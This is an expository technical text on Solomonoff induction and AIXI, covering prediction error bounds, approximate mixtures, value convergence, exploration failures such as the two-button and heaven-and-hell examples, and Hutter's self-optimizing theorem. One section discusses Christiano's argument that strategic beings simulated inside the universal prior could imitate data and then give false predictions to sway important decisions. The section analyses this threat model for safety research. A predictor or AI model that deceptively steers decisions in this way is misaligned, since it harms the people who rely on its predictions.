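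Errors of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to infinity, but their squares add up to about 1.64. Whether the bound on squared errors also limits the number of wrong guesses depends on how the predictor guesses. If it always guesses the more probable bit, each wrong guess has a squared error of at least 1/4, so the bound allows only finitely many. If it guesses at random in proportion to its probabilities, no single number bounds its expected wrong guesses on every sequence that follows the pattern.

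The proof of the upper bound uses a game. One player places probability on strings that break the pattern, and the other responds by placing probability on strings that follow it, trying to keep the first player's share small at every step along any branch. The second player has a computable winning strategy, which defines a semimeasure that ξ dominates. The dominance factor multiplies the errors directly, so the bound is exponential in k, whereas in Solomonoff's proof the factor appears inside a logarithm, which turns 2^k into k. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial bound holds for general patterns.

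For a k-bit classifier that runs within a fixed computable time limit, the sum of squared errors on the labels is at most a constant times k³ (log k)⁴, whatever the inputs are. The proof adapts a method of predicting by majority vote. When the candidate classifiers disagree about an input, at most half of them can be in the minority, so k groups are enough to organize about 2^k candidates. Ignoring the constants, the bound for k = 20 is about 3 million, compared with about 2 × 10^17 for a general pattern. The sum of the unsquared errors can still grow without limit, even for a classifier that always outputs 0.

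This remaining problem disappears if the mixture treats the inputs as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels. The errors themselves then add up to at most k ln 2, plus a constant. AIXI's mixture likewise treats actions as given, so the bound applies even if the agent's actions don't follow a computable rule.

| What the mixture predicts | Sum of errors | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
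| Every bit of a computable sequence | k ln 2 | k ln 2 |
| Bits that a computable pattern determines | no constant bound | k⁴ · 4^k |
| Labels from a classifier with a time limit | no constant bound | k³ (log k)⁴ |
| Labels, with inputs treated as given | k ln 2 | k ln 2 |

The first and last rows hold up to an additive constant, and the two middle rows up to a constant factor.

### The choice of universal machine

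Changing the universal machine can shift K(μ) by up to the length c of the translation program, which also changes the error bound. Suppose μ has a complexity of 100 bits on one machine and 1,100 bits on another. At ε = 0.1, the bound on Euclidean deviations rises from about 6,930 to about 76,200.

Young (2026) notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a sufficiently poor choice of universal machine can make the error bounds arbitrarily large. Averaging the mixtures that all universal machines define does not avoid this choice. Young proves that such an average is also the mixture of some universal machine, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine. For an agent that acts, a bad choice can do more damage than raising the number of prediction errors.

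### Predictors that only approximate the mixture

No program can compute ξ, so any real predictor can at best approximate it. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study a predictor ρ whose relative entropy from ξ over the whole sequence is at most η bits, so if ξ generated the data, ρ's expected log loss would exceed ξ's by at most η bits. They are interested in neural networks trained to predict sequences from many sources, because perfect training of this kind would produce the Bayesian mixture over those sources.

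In any particular environment μ, the expected sum of squared errors remains finite but can be much larger:

E[ Σ_t Σ_x (μ(x | past) − ρ(x | past))² ] ≤ 1.10 · ( log₂(1/w_μ) + η/w_μ ).

The bound for the exact mixture has only the logarithmic term. If w_μ is 2^−20 and η is a thousandth of a bit, that bound is about 13.9 and the bound for ρ is about 1,170. If w_μ is 2^−100, the second term in the bound for ρ exceeds 10^27 for the same η.

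A better proof could not remove the η/w_μ term. Suppose μ always produces the same binary sequence, and ξ gives some initial segment of it probability only q. Let ρ agree with ξ except on the η/q steps after that segment, where it gives each bit probability 1/2. Each altered prediction adds at most one bit of loss relative to ξ and is reached with probability at most q under ξ, so the expected total is at most η. In μ, the predictor is certain to reach all of these steps, and each adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of η/(2q). Li and Teng find infinitely many computable environments where q is about as small as w_μ, so the bound is tight up to a constant factor. They drafted the proofs with AI tools and then checked them, but this construction is short enough to verify by hand.

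The per-environment results also hold for relative entropy and squared Hellinger distance, with different constants. When performance is averaged over environments drawn from the prior, the squared error of ρ exceeds that of ξ by at most η ln 2, and the relative entropy by at most η, but no such bound holds for the Hellinger distance. In one counterexample, the sequence is all ones with probability 3/4 and all zeros with probability 1/4. The mixture gives the first 1 a probability of 3/4, but the average squared Hellinger distance is lowest at 9/10. Lowering the prediction slightly below 3/4 raises the Hellinger error in proportion to √η, which is much larger than η when η is small.

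Average error can therefore be low even when predictions in rare environments are very poor. If the test environments come from a different prior that gives no environment more than C times its original weight, the average squared error exceeds that of the exact mixture by at most an amount of order log C + Cη. Changing the universal machine can make C as large as 4^c, where c is the length of the translation program in bits. When c is 10, this multiplies η by up to about a million, whereas for the exact mixture the change adds only a term proportional to c.

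### Hypotheses that contain strategic reasoners

The approximate predictor in the rare-beginning example fails only because someone built it to fail at particular steps. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?* (2016) that the exact mixture could have a similar problem. The universal class includes programs that simulate universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings might evolve in some of these universes. They could work out that people elsewhere use a universal mixture to make important decisions. If the beings can control what their universe's program prints, they could reproduce those people's data exactly and then print something false when a wrong prediction would benefit them.

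This matters only if such programs have substantial weight. Christiano thinks they might, because the correct hypothesis must specify both the laws of physics and where in the universe the data comes from, and the location could take many bits to describe. The simulated beings could write their output in a place that is easy to describe, and they could concentrate on imitating data that feeds into important decisions. Their program might then be as short as the correct one, or shorter.

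The error bound limits how many wrong guesses simulated beings inside false hypotheses can cause. Suppose the data is binary and deterministic, and the false hypotheses that still fit it have a combined weight 2^20 times that of the true one. Each wrong guess incurs at least one bit of log loss, so it at least doubles the true hypothesis's share of the weight. The predictor can therefore make at most 20 more wrong guesses, however clever the simulated beings are.

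The reply is that the bound counts errors without regard to their consequences. A predictor could be right a billion times about trivial matters and wrong once about whether a machine is safe to switch on. Hutter's loss bounds do not solve this, because they assume that the loss on any single step is at most 1. If one step can carry a million times the ordinary loss, rescaling the losses to fit this assumption multiplies the bound by a million. Watching for disagreement between hypotheses may not help either, because the mixture can give almost all its probability to the wrong bit. At odds of 2^20 to 1 against the true hypothesis, it can give the true bit a probability of only about one in a million.

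The disagreement is therefore about how much weight these hypotheses have, which the error bound does not determine. The simulated beings would need a reason to interfere and enough computing power in their own universe to reproduce the data. Groups with different aims might output conflicting predictions, which would divide their weight. Christiano's comparison of program lengths is informal, and a change of universal machine can easily shift such a comparison by 20 bits, so the argument could be correct for one machine and wrong for another.

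## Prediction along the agent's own history

Hutter's loss bounds require that the predictor's actions not affect the sequence, but an agent's actions do, and the agent chooses them partly based on its mixture's predictions. The bound on prediction errors still holds under this feedback, but only for the histories that the agent's own actions produce.

For any fixed policy π, dominance holds for whole histories, ξ^π ≥ w_μ μ^π, because the action probabilities are the same on both sides and cancel. The error bound therefore follows as before, with percepts in place of symbols. On average over the histories that μ and π produce together, the relative entropies of the percept predictions sum to at most ln(1/w_μ), and so do the squared errors. If μ has a complexity of 100 bits, the expected number of errors above 0.1 is again at most about 6,930.

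The argument holds for every π, including AIXI's own policy, which depends on ξ but is still a fixed rule from histories to actions. The agent learns nothing about the environment from its own choice of action, since π gives each action the same probability whichever environment is true.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that also predict their own actions. For these agents, the action probabilities no longer cancel, so the hypothesis class must contain a correct description of the agent and its surroundings together. If it does, the predictions converge, even when the future does not resemble the past.

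### From the next percept to the value of a policy

An agent needs accurate predictions of more than the next percept, because the value of a policy depends on the whole future and small errors can accumulate. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 at every step until it breaks, then 0 forever, and the chance of a break is 1% per step. A model that assigns breaks almost zero probability is off by only about 0.01 on each percept. But at γ = 0.95, its estimate of the value of running the machine is almost 1, while the true value is about 0.83.

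A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins addresses this accumulation. It uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event, including events that concern the entire infinite future, such as "the machine never breaks". If every event with probability 0 under ξ^π also has probability 0 under μ^π, then the total variation distance between the two distributions of the future, given the history so far, goes to zero with probability one. The two distributions are then said to merge.

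Dominance guarantees this condition, because the true probability of any event is at most 1/w_μ times its probability under the mixture. Convergence of the next-step predictions alone would not be enough. Leike gives the example of Laplace's rule, which estimates the bias of a coin by counting past tosses. Its probability for the next toss converges to the true one. But if the true chance of heads is 0.3, the event "the long-run share of heads is exactly 0.3" has probability 1, while Laplace's rule gives it probability 0, because the rule is equivalent to a uniform prior over a continuum of biases. A mixture that gives the true coin positive weight also gives this event positive probability.

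The on-policy value convergence theorem in Leike's thesis follows almost at once. For every environment μ in the class and every policy π,

V_ξ^π(h) − V_μ^π(h) → 0

with probability one, along the histories h that μ and π produce. The value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, and two expectations of such a quantity cannot differ by more than the total variation distance. Hutter's 2005 book had a weaker version, with convergence in mean.

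The theorem holds for every summable discount, even one with a growing horizon, because merging covers the infinite future. Leike also shows that when the effective horizon is bounded, value estimates still converge if the predictor merges with the truth only over the next few steps, and value errors go to zero on average if it does so only on average over time. The second result applies to the speed prior in any environment whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. The speed prior is a variant of Solomonoff's mixture that penalizes programs for long running times.

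### Counting the value errors

Merging gives no rate of convergence, but for an agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead, the prediction bound implies only finitely many value errors. The derivation below uses standard inequalities and is not quoted from the literature.

Let k be the number of steps the value estimate covers, and let D be the relative entropy between μ^π and ξ^π over the next k percepts, given the history so far. By the chain rule, D is the expected sum of the next k one-step relative entropies. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the two distributions over these percepts is at most √(D/2). The k-step estimate can therefore be off by more than ε only at steps where D exceeds 2ε².

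Now add up D over all starting steps. The one-step term for any given percept belongs to at most k windows of length k, so the expected total is at most k times the expected sum of the one-step terms, or k ln(1/w_μ). Each value error uses up more than 2ε² of this total, so the expected number of steps at which the k-step estimate is off by more than ε is at most

k · ln(1/w_μ) / (2ε²).

For K(μ) = 100 bits, ε = 0.1 and k = 45, the bound is 45 × 69.3 / 0.02, or about 156,000 steps. At γ = 0.95, rewards after the first 45 steps carry 0.95^45 of the discount weight, slightly under 0.1, so leaving them out adds less than 0.1 to the error. The estimate of the full discounted value is therefore off by more than 0.2 on at most 156,000 steps in expectation.

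Under geometric discounting, we can get a better count by treating each future reward separately. The j-th reward from now has weight (1 − γ)γ^(j−1) and depends only on the next j percepts, so its expected size is off by at most √(D_j/2), where D_j is the relative entropy over those percepts. The square of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the squares. Summing over starting steps then gives the same bound as before, except that the average window length 1/(1 − γ) replaces k:

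ln(1/w_μ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)).

At γ = 0.95, the average window is 20 steps. The bound is about 69,300 for errors above 0.1 and 17,300 for errors above 0.2, including the distant rewards. If ξ is a semimeasure, both derivations still work when we treat its missing probability as an extra percept with no reward. The true environment never produces this percept, so it adds nothing to the relative entropy.

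Neither count extends to a horizon that grows in proportion to time. Under the discount 1/t², an agent at step t looks about 99t steps ahead, so the percept at step 1,000,000 falls within the horizon of about 990,000 earlier steps. The number of windows containing a given percept therefore grows without limit as the percept's time step increases, and the sum may be infinite. The value estimates still converge with probability one, but this argument does not bound the number of errors.

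### What the agent never tries

For the Bayes-optimal agent, V_ξ^π is the highest value that any policy has under ξ. By the theorem, this estimate eventually becomes accurate, so the agent cannot forever expect 0.9 from a policy whose true value is 0.5. But another policy may have a higher true value. If the estimate for the agent's own policy is accurate to within ε, and another policy is truly better by more than ε, then that other policy's value under ξ must be too low, because the agent would otherwise have chosen it.

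Acting on the mixture therefore tends to correct optimism but not pessimism. If ξ overestimates an action's value, the agent takes the action, and the low rewards reduce the weight of the environments in which it would have earned more. If ξ underestimates the value enough that the agent avoids the action, the agent never receives the evidence that would correct the error.

The earlier agent with two levers never pulled B for this reason. With two buttons, the permanent loss can be much larger. Button A always gives a reward of 0.5. Button B either gives 1 on every press (prior weight 0.3) or always gives 0. Let γ = 0.5, so the next reward carries half of the total discount weight and all later rewards carry the other half.

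If the agent tries B, the expected reward on that press is 0.3. Afterwards it knows which environment it is in. With probability 0.3 it keeps pressing B for a reward of 1 per step, and with probability 0.7 it goes back to A for 0.5 per step, an average of 0.65. The value of trying B is therefore 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.475. Pressing A forever has a value of 0.5, so the agent presses A.

As with the levers, pressing A leaves the weights unchanged, so the agent never tries B and predicts every reward perfectly. Its estimate of its own policy's value is also exact from the first step. But if B gives the higher reward, the optimal value is 1, and the agent falls 0.5 short of it at every step.

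The error bound does not reflect this loss. If B gives rewards, the mixture's probability for a reward from B is wrong by 0.7 at every step, but the agent never presses B, so the error never appears in its history. Leike describes this as the difference between learning the value of one's own actions and learning the value of counterfactual actions.

The mixture would have learned quickly if the agent had acted differently. Under a policy that starts with B, the log loss on the first reward is ln(1/0.3), or about 1.20. This is the most that the bound ln(1/w_μ) allows, and every later prediction is perfect. The bound holds under both policies, but only for the history each policy produces, and the agent observes only one of these histories.

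A more patient agent would try B. The value of trying it is 0.3 + 0.35γ, which exceeds 0.5 when γ is above 4/7, or about 0.57. But a smaller prior weight requires a higher γ. At prior weight 0.01, γ must be above about 0.99, and for any fixed γ below 1, the agent never tries B if the prior weight is small enough.

### Acting on an approximate mixture

In the two-button case, the agent uses the exact mixture, and its doubt about B is reasonable given its prior. A real agent would have to plan with an approximation, which can also make errors that the exact mixture would not. For a predictor that observes a sequence without influencing it, Li and Teng's bound on squared errors contains the term η/w_μ, where η is the predictor's excess log loss in bits. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) extends this analysis to agents.

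In this setting, a learner trains a model ρ on histories that a behavior policy β produces. Over an episode of fixed length, the expected log loss of ρ on these histories exceeds that of ξ by at most η bits. A planner then uses ρ to choose another policy π. The coverage coefficient κ is the largest factor by which π makes any combination of history and next action more likely than β does, when both act in the mixture environment. If β takes some action in one of every hundred episodes and π always takes it, κ is at least 100.

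In the true environment μ, under the new policy π, the expected sum of squared errors over the episode is at most

1.39 · ( log₂(1/w_μ) + κη/w_μ ).

The bound multiplies the rarity of the environment by the rarity of the actions. If w_μ is 2^−20, η is a thousandth of a bit and π equals β, then κ is 1 and the bound is about 1,480. With the same w_μ and η but a κ of 100, the bound is about 145,000. The squared error at one step never exceeds 2, so the larger bound is informative only for episodes longer than about 72,700 steps.

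An example with three rounds shows how the two factors combine. In training, the agent takes a certain action in the first round in 1% of episodes. The second percept reveals whether the environment is a rare one with prior weight 0.01. The rare action and the rare environment therefore occur together in one training episode in 10,000. If ρ is correct except after this combination, where it assigns probability 0.75 to one outcome of a fair coin toss, the error adds about 0.00002 bits to the training loss. But an agent that always takes the rare action always encounters this error when it is in the rare environment.

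The prior factor 1/w_μ applies only once the history contains evidence for the rare environment. If the history before each counted prediction does not distinguish the environments, this factor disappears from the penalty term and only κ remains. In other cases the full product is unavoidable. Suwandi proves that within a single universal mixture, infinitely many computable environments have excess errors of order κη · 2^K(μ) for suitably chosen models ρ. The construction adapts Li and Teng's rare beginning and adds an action rarely taken in training. Even computable models can have errors this large.

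For decisions, the relevant loss is the value that the agent gives up by planning with ρ instead of ξ. Suppose the planner finds a policy whose value under ρ is within ζ of the best available. Suwandi shows that its value under ξ then falls short of the Bayes-optimal value by at most

ζ + 0.59 · √η · (√κ₁ + √κ₂),

where κ₁ is the coverage coefficient of the Bayes-optimal policy and κ₂ that of the policy the planner chose. With perfect planning, both coefficients equal to 100 and η = 0.001, the bound is 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. To guarantee a loss below 0.05, η would have to be below about 0.00002.

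Training must cover both policies. Suppose a safe action gives reward 1 with probability 1/2 and an untried action gives it with probability 9/10, but ρ estimates the second probability as 1/10. If training used only the safe action, ρ has no excess training loss. The planner stays with the safe action and gets 0.4 less reward on average than the untried action would give. The agent's history looks the same as in the two-button case, although here the exact mixture would have chosen correctly.

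Poor coverage of the chosen policy leads to the opposite error. Suppose that one sequence of 20 binary actions gives a reward with probability 1/4 and every other sequence does so with probability 1/2, but the model wrongly predicts 3/4 for that one sequence. Random training actions produce it about once in a million episodes, so the mistake adds less than a millionth of a bit to the training loss. The planner picks this sequence because it has the highest predicted reward, so the chance of a reward falls from 1/2 to 1/4. With the exact mixture, dominance limits the total error from such optimism, but a small training loss under β does not imply that ρ dominates μ.

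The coefficient κ becomes infinite if the agent has any chance of taking an action that training never included. Suwandi therefore also gives a bound that stays finite in this case. For any c ≥ 1, the error in a policy's value is at most 0.59 · √(cη) plus the probability that the policy enters a branch that is more than c times as likely under the policy as it was in training. With c = 50, η = 0.001 and a 2% chance of entering such a branch, the error is at most about 0.15. But this probability depends on the ideal mixture, and an ordinary dataset may not be enough to estimate it.

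All of these planning results compare the agent with the Bayes-optimal agent, not with one that knows μ. In the two-button case, a perfect approximation would still press A forever. The guarantees are also averages over the prior, so they guarantee little in any single environment. If two actions are tied under ξ, an arbitrarily small error in ρ can change which one the agent chooses. This does not reduce the average reward, but the agent may lose the entire reward in one of the environments. Suwandi's proofs also assume a finite horizon and predicted probabilities that add up to 1, so applying them to AIXI's semimeasures requires further choices about how to handle the missing probability.

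### Does AIXI inherit Solomonoff's guarantees?

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), an overview for a wider audience, states that AIXI "inherits the optimality guarantees from Solomonoff Induction". It describes these guarantees as the lowest cumulative prediction error and the fewest prediction mistakes, on average over all computable environments.

The claim is largely right for predictions along AIXI's own history, because the same ln(1/w_μ) limits the errors whatever the agent does. But the comparison with other predictors assumes that they all see the same data, and agents that act differently see different data. In the two-button case where B gives the higher reward, an agent that always presses A makes no prediction errors. An agent that tries B makes one error and then receives twice as much reward forever, so counting only prediction errors ranks the worse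 agent higher.

Genewein and colleagues state that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the prior, not that AIXI is the best agent in every environment. The example agrees with this, since pressing A is worth 0.5 on average and trying B only 0.475. AIXI is optimal in this sense by definition, so its optimality does not depend on Solomonoff's theorem.

Their claim that AIXI implicitly solves the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, and stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about the environment, needs more qualification. The two-button agent never starts exploring, although it gives B a 30% chance of yielding twice as much reward as A, because it expects to lose too much reward by finding out. That expected loss depends on the prior and the discount. The problem extends beyond small classes. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, cites a 2010 result by Laurent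 Orseau that AIXI itself does not explore enough to be asymptotically optimal.

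## Hutter's theorem: the mixture agent succeeds wherever success is possible on every history

Despite Orseau's result, mixture agents can approach the optimal value in some classes of environments. In 2002 Hutter proved that if some sequence of policies comes arbitrarily close to the optimal value in every environment of a countable class, then so does the Bayes-optimal agent for that class. He calls such policies self-optimizing, a term from control theory. The only other assumption about the environments is that the true one is in the class. The existence of self-optimizing policies is also necessary, because the Bayes-optimal agent cannot do what no policy can do.

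The first version of the theorem concerns the average reward of an agent that maximizes its expected total reward under ξ over a fixed lifespan of m steps. Suppose that for every m there is a policy π_m, and that the average reward per step of these policies approaches the best possible average in every environment of the class as m grows. Then the average reward of this Bayes-optimal agent also approaches the best possible average in μ.

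This version compares different agents, one for each lifespan, because the best plan for 1,000 steps may differ from the first 1,000 steps of the best plan for a million. It does not describe a single agent that improves with age. One could move the planning limit forward as the agent ages, but Hutter warns that a rule such as "at step k, plan up to step k²" can perform very poorly.

The second version uses discounting and does describe a single agent. Suppose there is a sequence of policies π_1, π_2, … where π_t takes over at step t, after whatever history h has occurred. Each policy may differ from the one before it, so π_8 need not continue the plan π_7 began. If the gap between the optimal value and the value of π_t goes to zero in every environment of the class, then the Bayes-optimal agent's gap in μ also goes to zero with probability one. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau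 Moya and colleagues, 2023) restates this version for histories that μ and an arbitrary policy produce together. The Bayes-optimal agent may therefore take over from another agent, provided the condition holds on the history it inherits.

### The proof

Value is linear in the environment, because the mixture is a weighted sum and an expected reward is a sum over histories of probability times reward. So for any policy π,

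V_ξ^π = Σ_ν w_ν V_ν^π.

In the two-button case with γ = 0.5, the policy that tries B first has value 1 if B gives reward and 0.25 if it does not. Its value under ξ is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.475, as before.

Now let G_ν(π) be the gap between the optimal value in ν and the value of π in ν. Write π_ξ for the Bayes-optimal policy and let π be any other policy. Then

w_μ G_μ(π_ξ) ≤ Σ_ν w_ν G_ν(π_ξ) ≤ Σ_ν w_ν G_ν(π).

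The first inequality holds because no gap is negative, so the μ term cannot exceed the whole sum. The second holds because π_ξ has the highest weighted value, and so the smallest weighted average gap. Dividing by w_μ shows that the Bayes-optimal agent's gap in μ is at most 1/w_μ times the weighted average gap of any other policy.

If π comes from a self-optimizing sequence, each of its gaps goes to zero. In a finite class, their weighted average does too. In an infinite class, finitely many environments carry all but an arbitrarily small part s of the total weight. The gaps in these environments all eventually become small, and the remaining environments add at most s to the average because no gap exceeds 1. This proves the average-reward version.

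In the discounted version, the agent has already seen a history, so the bound uses the updated weights instead of the prior ones. The loss in μ is at most the average gap divided by the updated weight of μ. The bound would be useless if that weight could fall to zero, so Hutter has to rule that out.

He considers the ratio z of the mixture's probability for the percepts so far to their true probability. The current weight of μ is w_μ/z. If the true environment produces the next percept e after action a, the expected value of the new ratio is

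Σ_e μ(e | h, a) · ξ(he)/μ(he) = Σ_e ξ(he)/μ(h) ≤ ξ(h)/μ(h),

where the sum runs over percepts that μ can produce, and the notation leaves out the past actions. A non-negative quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value is called a supermartingale, and a theorem of Joseph Doob implies that it converges to a finite number with probability one. If z stays finite, the weight of μ stays above some positive number.

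A standard inequality for supermartingales also implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of μ never falls below δ w_μ. In the earlier example of a fair coin and a rival hypothesis that every symbol is 1, ten ones in a row reduce the coin's weight to 1/1,025, but a fair coin produces such a run with a probability of only 1/1,024.

Hutter's written proof has a small gap, because his lemma about averages assumes fixed weights and the updated weights keep changing. In an infinite class, weight might shift toward the environments that the finite selection left out. The supermartingale argument also covers this case when applied to the combined probability that those environments give the percepts, divided by the true probability. This ratio starts at s, so the total updated weight of those environments exceeds a given η at some time with probability at most s/(η w_μ). A larger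 finite selection makes this bound as small as desired.

### What the factor 1/w_μ means for speed

With the usual prior, 1/w_μ is 2^K(μ), or about a million when K(μ) is 20 bits. If another policy loses at most 5 units of reward over m steps in every environment, the theorem guarantees only that the Bayes-optimal agent loses at most about 5 million units in μ. The prediction bound depends on the natural logarithm of 1/w_μ, which is about 13.9.

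The loss of an acting agent cannot, in general, be bounded in proportion to K(μ). Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) gives an example with many possible actions, only one of which gives a reward. If the actions are N = 2^20 buttons, about a million, each possible winner has a complexity of about 20 bits. Whatever order an agent tries the buttons in, there is an environment where it fails N − 1 times, while an agent that knows the winning button never fails.

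A predictor makes at most about 20 wrong guesses on a deterministic sequence of the same complexity, because each wrong guess rules out at least half of the remaining weight. A failed press rules out only one of the million buttons. The mixture also assigns a high probability of failure to most presses, so a failure usually adds little to its prediction error. Over the whole search, the log losses add up to ln N, or 13.9, even if the agent has failed a million times.

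The general bound can still be very loose. Trying the buttons in order loses (N − 1)/2 rewards on average over the class, so the lemma bounds the Bayes-optimal agent's loss in any single environment by N(N − 1)/2, about 550 billion. With equal weights and a long enough life, that agent actually loses at most N − 1, because it never repeats a button before finding one that gives a reward.

Hutter suggests that even a bound of order 2^K(μ) can become useful later in the agent's life, because the complexity of μ given the history then replaces K(μ), as it does for prediction errors. For example, an agent has almost nothing left to search for once it has read a note naming the right button, but the environment has to supply that note.

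### The condition must hold on every action history

In the discounted version, Hutter allows arbitrary past actions. If the premise holds for a given sequence of actions, so does the conclusion. One usually wants the conclusion for the actions the Bayes-optimal agent takes, but these are hard to work out in advance, so in practice one has to prove the premise for all action histories.

In the two-button case, some policies become optimal in both environments. One such policy presses B once and then stays with whichever button is better, so it loses nothing on its own history from the second step on. Yet with γ = 0.5, the Bayes-optimal agent presses A forever, even if B is better.

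This is consistent with the theorem because the premise fails on the history A, A, A and so on. A policy that takes over at any point on that history still has no evidence about what B does. Pressing B at once loses 0.25 in value if B gives no reward, and never pressing it loses 0.5 if B does. Even a policy that randomizes between them cannot bring both losses below 1/6, however late it takes over. It is therefore not enough for some policy to succeed on its own history.

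The premise does hold under a discount with a growing horizon. With γ_t = 1/t², the next reward accounts for about 1/t of the remaining weight, so a wasted press of B at step 1,000 lowers the value by only about 0.0005. The policy "press B now if it is still untested, then keep the better button" comes arbitrarily close to optimal in both environments, whatever the agent did before. The theorem then implies that the Bayes-optimal agent also succeeds.

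We can also calculate when the agent first tries B. Compared with trying B one step later, trying it now changes only two expected rewards. The reward at this step falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the reward at the next step rises from 0.3 to 0.65. Trying B now is therefore better if 0.35 γ_{t+1} exceeds 0.2 γ_t, that is, if γ_{t+1}/γ_t is above 4/7. Under the discount 1/t², the ratio is 0.5625 at step 3 and 0.64 at step 4, so the agent presses B at step 4. If the prior weight of a paying B is 0.01 instead of 0.3, the ratio must exceed 98/99, which delays the first press to step 197.

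Under geometric discounting the ratio is γ at every step, so an agent that prefers to wait at the first step waits forever. If γ_{t+1}/γ_t goes to 1, the ratio eventually passes the threshold for every positive prior weight.

### Ergodic Markov decision processes

Hutter mainly applies the theorem to Markov decision processes, in which the last observation serves as the state. He calls such a process ergodic if there is a policy under which the agent visits every state infinitely often with probability one. This is weaker than the definition many authors use, which requires the same of every policy. It still ensures that no action permanently cuts the agent off from any state. The two-button case is a simple example with a single state.

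For the average-reward version, he describes a policy under which the agent acts at random for the first k steps of an m-step life and estimates the transition probabilities from what it observes. For the remaining steps, the agent acts as would be optimal if these estimates were exact. The random phase loses at most a fraction k/m of the total reward. The estimates have errors of order 1/√k, which lower the average reward by an amount of the same order. Choosing k = m^(2/3) makes both losses shrink as m^(−1/3). With a million steps, the agent explores for 10,000 steps, or 1% of its life, and its estimates have errors of order 1/100.

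If the class is finite, the theorem gives the Bayes-optimal agent the same rate, multiplied by 1/w_μ. Because the rate is a cube root, this factor increases the number of steps needed for a given accuracy by 1/w_μ cubed. If the explore-first policy needs a million steps to come within 0.01 of the optimal average, and μ has a weight of 2^−20, the guarantee for the Bayes-optimal agent at the same accuracy begins only at about 10^24 steps. The agent may reach that accuracy much earlier, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

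The rate also leaves out a constant that depends on the environment. Hutter's proof uses a lower bound on the probability that random actions lead from one state to another within n − 1 steps, where n is the number of states. With 10 states, 2 actions and a smallest non-zero transition probability of 0.1, this bound is (0.1/2)^9, about 2 × 10^−12. In an infinite class these constants may have no upper limit, so Hutter states a rate only for finite classes, although convergence also holds for countable ones. There are uncountably many ergodic processes, but those with rational transition probabilities form a countable class that can approximate any of them arbitrarily closely.

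For the discounted version, the policy that takes over at step t ignores the entire history. It acts at random for a while, estimates the transition probabilities from the new data, and then exploits them. Ignoring the old data is wasteful, but it lets the policy work after any sequence of past actions, as the theorem requires.

The random phase must become longer as t grows, so that the estimates become exact in the limit, while its share of the remaining discount weight must go to zero. Both are possible if γ_{t+1}/γ_t goes to 1, because the share carried by any fixed number of steps then goes to zero. The discount 1/t² satisfies this condition, but geometric discounting does not. At γ = 0.95, 14 random steps carry just over half of the remaining weight however large t is, so a long random phase always takes up most of that weight.

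Catt and colleagues remark that there may be no widely recognized classes that admit self-optimizing policies under geometric discounting. Pure prediction tasks do admit such policies, because the predictor sees the correct answer whatever it guesses and never has to give up reward for information. Hutter also lists some partially observable processes, repeated games, and processes in which the next percept depends on the last several observations as admitting them, but these results are not specifically about geometric discounting.

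In each of these cases, the theorem concerns the agent whose mixture covers exactly that class. It does not imply that AIXI succeeds in every ergodic Markov decision process, because AIXI's mixture also contains every other computable environment, and the theorem's premise would have to hold for all of them. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that, for some universal machines, AIXI can get stuck in any loop that gives some reward in such a process.

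### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans by searching through all possible futures. Catt and colleagues define a variant, Self-AIXI, that replaces most of this search with predictions of its own behavior. It keeps a mixture ζ over policies as well as the mixture ξ over environments, and updates ζ on its own past actions. At each step it takes the action with the highest value under ξ, assuming it will then act as ζ predicts.

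Self-AIXI is also self-optimizing if, under ξ, the value of ζ falls short of the value of the self-optimizing sequence π_t by at most an amount that goes to zero. Self-AIXI chooses the best action at every step, so it does at least as well as ζ under ξ, and therefore almost as well as π_t. Hutter's argument then applies with a small extra term. Catt and colleagues have not yet shown that any interesting pair of environment class and policy class satisfies the condition.

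They also prove that Self-AIXI's value converges to that of AIXI in expectation, under a further assumption about the actions it does not take. *A Model-Free Universal AI* reports that this assumption has been criticized as unjustified and proposes a repair in which Self-AIXI takes a random action with a small fixed probability. If the agent's classes contain the true environment and its own policy, the repaired agent's value eventually stays within ε of the optimum on its own history. A gap remains because the agent never stops taking random actions.

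The same paper introduces AIQI, an agent that lacks the self-optimizing property. AIQI has no model of the environment. It directly predicts how much reward will follow each action, based on what followed similar actions in the past. If it takes over from another agent, it learns how valuable each action was when followed by that agent's later choices. Suppose a first move leads to high reward only with the right second move, which the earlier agent rarely made. AIQI then assigns the first move a low value, although it would be the best choice for an agent that knew how to continue. AIXI avoids this error because it learns how the environment responds and works out the best continuation itself.

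### Heaven and hell

The class of all computable environments does not satisfy the premise. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives an example with two environments and two actions, 0 and 1. In one environment, taking action 0 first leads permanently to heaven, where every reward is 1, and taking action 1 first leads permanently to hell, where every reward is 0. In the other environment, the two outcomes are reversed.

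An agent that knows which environment it is in gets a reward of 1 at every step. An agent that does not know must choose blindly, and the choice that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other. A policy that flips a coin has an expected average reward of 1/2 in both. So no policy approaches the optimal average in both environments, however long it runs. Both environments can be computed by very short programs, so every class that contains all computable environments contains them. The premise of the theorem's average-reward version is therefore false for AIXI, and that version gives no guarantee.

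The discounted version compares policies only from the current step on. All policies are equally good in hell, so an agent that has made the fatal choice has no gap left. The example therefore needs a third action, "wait", which gives no reward and leaves the choice open. After any number of waits, the optimal value is still 1 in both environments. A policy that takes over at that point has no information about which choice is right, so its values in the two environments add up to at most 1. Its gap is at least 1/2 in one of them at every step, so the premise fails on the history where the agent has always waited.

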